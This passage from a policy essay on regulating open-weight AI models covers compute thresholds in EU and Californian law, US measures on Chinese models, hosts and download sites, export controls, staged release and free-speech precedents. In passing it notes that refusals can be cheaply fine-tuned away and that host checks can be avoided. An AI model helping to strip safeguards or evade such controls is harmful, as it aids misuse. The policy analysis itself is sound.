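The Commission can also order a developer to withdraw or recall a model. The developer of an open model could take down its own copy, but not anyone else's. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act partly reflects this limit. As Özcan and colleagues explain, it encourages open developers to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the companies that build on their models.

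California set its limit ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers of these models must publish a report on each new one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The law has no exemption for open weights, but developers don't need approval to release a model.

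As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so K3 would pass the European limit at about 16 trillion training tokens and the Californian limit at about 160 trillion. The largest Chinese training runs used roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is over the European limit and well under the Californian one.

Muse Glimmer, with 30 billion weights, would have to be trained on 56 trillion tokens to reach even the European limit. Small models can therefore fall outside the stricter rules while becoming as capable as older models that were large enough to be covered. Distillation makes this more likely, though the Act counts the computation a developer spends on generating training data. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model generally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original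 training computation. Fine-tuning away a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that, so someone who does it generally avoids those duties.

### The decision to release

An authority can keep a model's weights private only until the developer publishes them. In 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on telecommunications policy, reported on whether the US government should restrict open weights. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for good. It advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it against agreed warning signs, and be ready to act. President Biden had ordered the report in a 2023 executive order that also required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, so the government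 lost one of its main sources of the evidence that NTIA had advised it to collect.

The White House finished a voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August 2026. Wang (2026) reports in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* that officials had not disclosed the document, the measures testers would use or the starting date. The next day, officials told American companies in a closed meeting that Chinese open-weight models would be exempt from the tests, according to unnamed people quoted in The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. It is unclear from the article whether American open-weight models are also exempt.

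Washington could hardly have made Moonshot take part in a voluntary scheme, so the exemption matters less than it sounds. But it meant officials were asking for early access to closed American models, which their developers can still correct after release, and not to open models, which nobody can correct once they are out.

Officials have had more influence over closed models than over open ones. ChinaTechNews' *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reports that CNBC's sources said in July that the administration was deciding which companies could use the newest closed models. It also reports that a White House official denied that the administration approves releases.

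Congress has considered making some of this compulsory. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would make large frontier developers disclose the risks they had assessed before each release and hire licensed auditors every six months. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that fines could reach $1 million per violation per day. The draft would also bar states for three years from regulating how developers build models, which could displace much of California's law. The draft covers companies with revenue above $500 million, so a smaller laboratory could publish an equally capable model without an audit.

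A second bill followed the Hugging Face intrusion in July. *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the bill would let the government shut down or restrict risky models. This power could stop a hosted model in minutes. If a model's weights are public, officials could order companies to stop running it, but they would have no direct way to shut down other people's copies.

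Publishing the weights does let authorities test a model without asking the developer. The US government's testers at CAISI did this with DeepSeek V4 Pro. DeepSeek had presented the model as roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI judged it closer to the older GPT-5, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. The Decoder suspects that the agency has a political agenda, but because the weights are open, sceptics can repeat the tests.

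### Download sites

Most developers post their weights on Hugging Face, which can remove a file or require users to identify themselves before downloading it. Neither the AI Act nor California's law makes such sites test the models they host. A government could impose that duty, and it would affect many people at once because only a few sites matter for distributing weights.

Oversight of the websites that host model weights would not reach copies already in circulation. In February 2023, Meta offered its first Llama model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, someone had posted the weights as a torrent, which lets users share files directly with one another, with no central server to shut down. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but the copies stayed available. Developers outside the United States can also use other hosting sites, including Alibaba's ModelScope.

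Removal works somewhat better against very large models because they are harder to share. K3 would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second, and anyone sharing a copy has to store and send all of it. A compressed Muse Glimmer takes 21 minutes at that speed and fits on a cheap memory stick.

Modified versions of open models are also hard to oversee. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's China committee compare Chinese models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove. Officials could find a radio on a tower, but a model is harder to trace because anyone can rename it, alter it and build it into another product without saying where it came from. Developers can try to put an identifying signal in the weights, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* acknowledges that such signals are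 harder to preserve in open models.

### Hosting companies and home computers

Few people own the machines needed to run K3, so most of its users depend on a hosting company. The host knows who pays, can look for signs of misuse and can close an account. A government can order the host to keep records, check customers' identities or stop offering the model. When people run a model on their own laptops, there is no host to receive such orders.

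| Point of control | Kimi K3 | Muse Glimmer |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Governments can license exports of data-centre chips | Shops sell suitable gaming cards to the public |
| Training | Large enough to pass the EU limit with 16 trillion tokens | Needs 56 trillion tokens to pass it |
| Release | A government can require tests if it has authority over the developer | The same |
| Download | Sites can remove the file, and its size makes copying slow | Sites can remove the file, but people can easily pass on copies |
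| Use | Usually through a host that can monitor and refuse customers | Only the user needs to know |

Control over hosts has limits. A customer can rent bare machines and load K3 onto them, and the hosting company will know the size of the rental but may never see a prompt. The customer can also use a host in another country, or spend about $89,200 on four linked Macs and run a slow copy privately. A determined group could do any of these. Hosts' checks are more likely to stop the much larger number of people with little money or expertise, if the checks apply wherever those people can rent.

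A law that made hosts inspect every conversation would also reduce privacy for all users, including the hospitals and law firms that choose open models for that privacy. Checking the identity of customers who rent dozens of data-centre chips is less intrusive and would not affect a student who rents one chip for an afternoon.

When a model runs on a home computer, authorities lose the log of requests, the account they could suspend, the filter they could have the company improve, and any chance of correcting the model. They can still punish what people do with it. Breaking into a computer is a crime whichever model was used, and police can search a suspect's machine with a warrant. But they need a reason to suspect that person, and they usually have one only after the harm has happened or somebody has reported the plan. Investigating afterwards may be acceptable for fraud but plainly isn't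 for a pandemic virus, so control has to come earlier or from outside AI, such as from the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

### The dispute over Chinese models

American officials were already worried about Chinese models when Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July 2026. Four days later, Axios reported that they were looking for ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models without formally banning them. The options included procurement limits and cybersecurity warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also considered adding Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send American technology to companies on that list. Later in July, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could sanction Chinese companies that had stolen American technology through distillation.

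The industry's letter against restrictions appeared on 24 July. Forlini describes nearly everyone she spoke to as opposed to a ban, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who wouldn't quite say so but kept repeating that OpenAI believes in access. The administration was divided. In August, the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

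Remler (2026), in *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, argued that neither banning advanced Chinese models nor ignoring their risks would serve American interests, and looked for a policy in between.

Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the US government had not put any Chinese laboratory on the Entity List for distillation. Anthropic had made its own changes, including one that stops customers from editing earlier parts of a conversation to draw out the model's reasoning. In October, the government also made public an order banning DeepSeek from federal civilian systems.

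In November, US officials discussed requiring companies such as Airbnb to state on their websites that they use Chinese models. Reuters reported that the aim was to discourage use without new restrictions, and that it was not yet clear whether the idea would become a rule (*Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, Hindustan Times). Reuters had also found a US government website using an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations.

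The House committees then asked for much more in their report of 20 November. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, the report's 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and ending the use of federal cybersecurity grants to buy them. Congress would have to turn most of the recommendations into law.

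By late November, the dispute had led to a ban on one developer in one part of the government, tighter chip rules and considerable pressure, but no restriction on private companies' use of Chinese models. That outcome seems reasonable with regard to misuse, because a ban on private use would mostly have affected businesses that obey the law, as Amodei argued in July. Such a ban might have helped protect companies from hidden flaws in the models they use, but a ban limited to government and critical systems provides much of that benefit with less disruption.

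### What export controls can reach

American export regulations generally don't cover published technology and software. A January 2025 rule, which the Commerce Department has since rescinded, would have required licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, but it also exempted published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, writes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

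The Entity List does little to restrict the use of a model whose weights are already public. The Commerce Department added Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, to the list in January 2025. Eighteen months later Hugging Face, an American company, was running Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own servers. The list restricts what Americans send to Zhipu, but Hugging Face was using weights that Zhipu had released to everyone.

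Export law had far more effect on closed models. The June order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone because, as Khawam explains, it couldn't check each user's nationality in real time. Export law therefore most affects the models that a government can already supervise. If officials use it often, customers will have another reason to move to models it can't restrict.

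Export controls probably work best on chips, since chips can't be downloaded. But chip controls mostly slow rival states, and they do much less to stop a criminal using a model that someone else has already trained.

### Tests and staged release

Amodei's proposal for mandatory tests of open and closed models would fill the gap that the August framework leaves. The main difficulty is jurisdiction, because the United States can require Meta to test a model before publishing it but can't require this of Moonshot. It could forbid American companies to host untested models, which would give large foreign developers a reason to cooperate if they wanted American customers. But users could still run small models on their own computers. If only American developers had to test their models, users might also have to choose between tested American models and newer, untested Chinese ones.

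This is a reason to seek an agreement with China. Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate better if it had strong open models of its own, because each government would then be accepting limits on its own developers. If only China had frontier open models, an American proposal for joint standards would look like an attempt to hold back a competitor.

At least one Chinese developer, Z.ai, supports such limits. It wrote the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* with Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and the framework was published in November 2026. The framework sorts models into three zones. A developer can publish a green model in full with ordinary precautions. It should restrict access to a yellow model or release it in stages, for instance to approved researchers first. It should suspend the release of a red model, which is one that has crossed a line such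 as giving serious help with a biological attack.

The framework's most useful rule is that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. Testers should judge an open model by what a well-funded team could get it to do after modifying it. The framework also takes society's defences into account, so a model that is too dangerous to publish now might be acceptable later, once defenders have prepared.

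Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 is the framework's example of staged release. Selected security partners tested it first, other users then got access through Z.ai's servers, and the company published the weights last. The House committees say that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, CAISI's parent agency, identified GLM-5.3 as the open-weight model most capable at hacking so far, and that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

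These accounts are compatible, because the stages gave defenders some notice but did not keep the finished weights from attackers once the developer chose to complete the process. The framework lets the developer decide which zone its own model is in, and a company that wants customers has an incentive to rate it yellow or green. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. That would at least put the burden of proof on the developer, but it would mean little unless an outside body judged the proof.

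Staged release works best while the model stays on the developer's servers, because the developer can reverse each stage. Sending weights to a limited group is riskier because they can leak, as the weights of Meta's first Llama model did in 2023.

### Encouraging safer American models

Other proposals would use rewards. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving developers antitrust protection in exchange for regular open releases. Each model would have to pass independent tests first, which would give an outside tester power over its release without a general licensing law. The institute admits that the models would have to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe to publish and of little use for copying the developers' best work. It thinks a narrow range of models would meet these conditions.

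The range may get narrower. Developers can remove much dangerous biological knowledge from a model, but they can't yet remove hacking ability without damaging its programming ability, which many customers want. If the best Chinese open model is good at hacking, an American one would either match it, and perhaps fail the test, or fall short as a product. A fixed schedule would add pressure to pass a doubtful model. Laboratories could also decline the exchange and publish nothing.

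The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which Congress had advanced by early September, is more modest. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) says it would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Global Times' *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, a hostile editorial in a Chinese state newspaper, names Representative Gabe Evans as the sponsor and accuses Congress of a double standard. The accusation has some merit, because an American model with its refusals removed is as useful to a criminal as a Chinese one of the same ability. Regular warnings could still help businesses that have never checked which model their software uses.

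Hedlin proposes that the government promise to reward open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, paying only when a developer delivers. He thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. But the plan deals directly with the question of who pays to train a model that everyone can copy, and the government could make resistance to tampering a condition of payment.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

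Any American law requiring a licence to publish weights would probably face a First Amendment challenge. The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a military technology, required a licence to export it, and counted posting it on the internet as export.

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal court held in 1996 that its source code was speech, and a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed in 1999. The judges reasoned that programmers use source code to explain ideas, and that officials had almost unlimited discretion to refuse permission in advance, which American courts rarely allow for speech. The panel stressed that it wasn't deciding that all software is expressive. The full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its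 rules in 2000 and the rehearing never produced a ruling, so the case is a weaker precedent than people often suppose.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. The Sixth Circuit ruled in 2000 that source code is protected as speech because it communicates ideas about programming, but added that courts should also consider what the code does. A government that regulates what code does, and not the ideas in it, has to show that it has an important interest and that the rule restricts no more speech than necessary. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met that test.

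These cases are hard to apply to weights. People don't write weights and can't read them, so weights resemble a program's compiled form more than its source code, and the panel in Bernstein had emphasised that people read source code. But researchers publish weights so that others can study them, and a scientist may communicate through a table of numbers that no one reads from beginning to end. A court might well treat publishing weights as speech but allow a narrow restriction on a model that testers had shown could help make a pandemic virus. A broad licensing system with vague standards would be much easier to challenge.

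A ban on Chinese models could also face a First Amendment challenge. Foreign companies abroad generally have no such rights, but their American readers do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad. An American researcher could argue that downloading Qwen is similar to receiving that mail. The argument would be weak against rules on which models federal agencies run or which chips companies export, which gives officials another reason to prefer those rules.

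### The lag as time to prepare

If open models match today's frontier in several months, and models that run on gaming cards match it in about a year, overseers have some time to prepare before a dangerous ability in a closed model spreads. To use that time, someone has to find the ability by testing the closed model, the people who can act on it have to be told, and the defence has to be ready before then.

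The time to prepare for a model's hacking abilities before an open model matches them can be short. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected partners in April 2026 so that they could find and repair flaws. If the House committees' unnamed developer is right, they had five months before GLM-5.3 caught up. The White House launched a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities with private companies in mid-July, more than three months into that period. Five months may be enough to repair flaws in a well-maintained browser, but not in a hospital's old equipment.

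Attackers also use models that are less capable than the best. The House committees report that in late September and early October someone broke into several of South Korea's largest banks with an open-source Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The committees conclude that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. Even a six-month lag protects only organisations that have used the time to fix the vulnerabilities older models can already find.

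In biology, the lag is long enough to tighten checks on orders for synthetic DNA, and perhaps to buy equipment that detects new outbreaks. It is far too short to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine. Governments would have to begin that work before they had evidence from any model that it was necessary.

Officials can get earlier warning by testing closed models before release. Anthropic held back at least one finished model for more than three months in 2026, and a government with access to such a model could start preparing that much sooner. This is a strong argument for early testing of closed models, even though the worry is about open ones.

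Governments can also act after a large open model is released. The Center for a New American Security wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Center's report. The report also proposes alerts from the US cybersecurity agency and a centre where companies would share information about AI threats. Three days is enough to run prepared tests, though probably not to retrain the model and find the worst it can do. An early assessment could still help hosts decide which models to watch and software companies decide which flaws to fix first.

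Hosts could still usefully control access to a model of K3's size for perhaps another six months or more, until a model of similar ability fits on a gaming card. During that period, checking who rents large numbers of chips would gain the most time. If a dangerous ability first appears in a small open model, hosts would have almost no time to control access to it, so testers need to examine small models as well as those above a computation limit.
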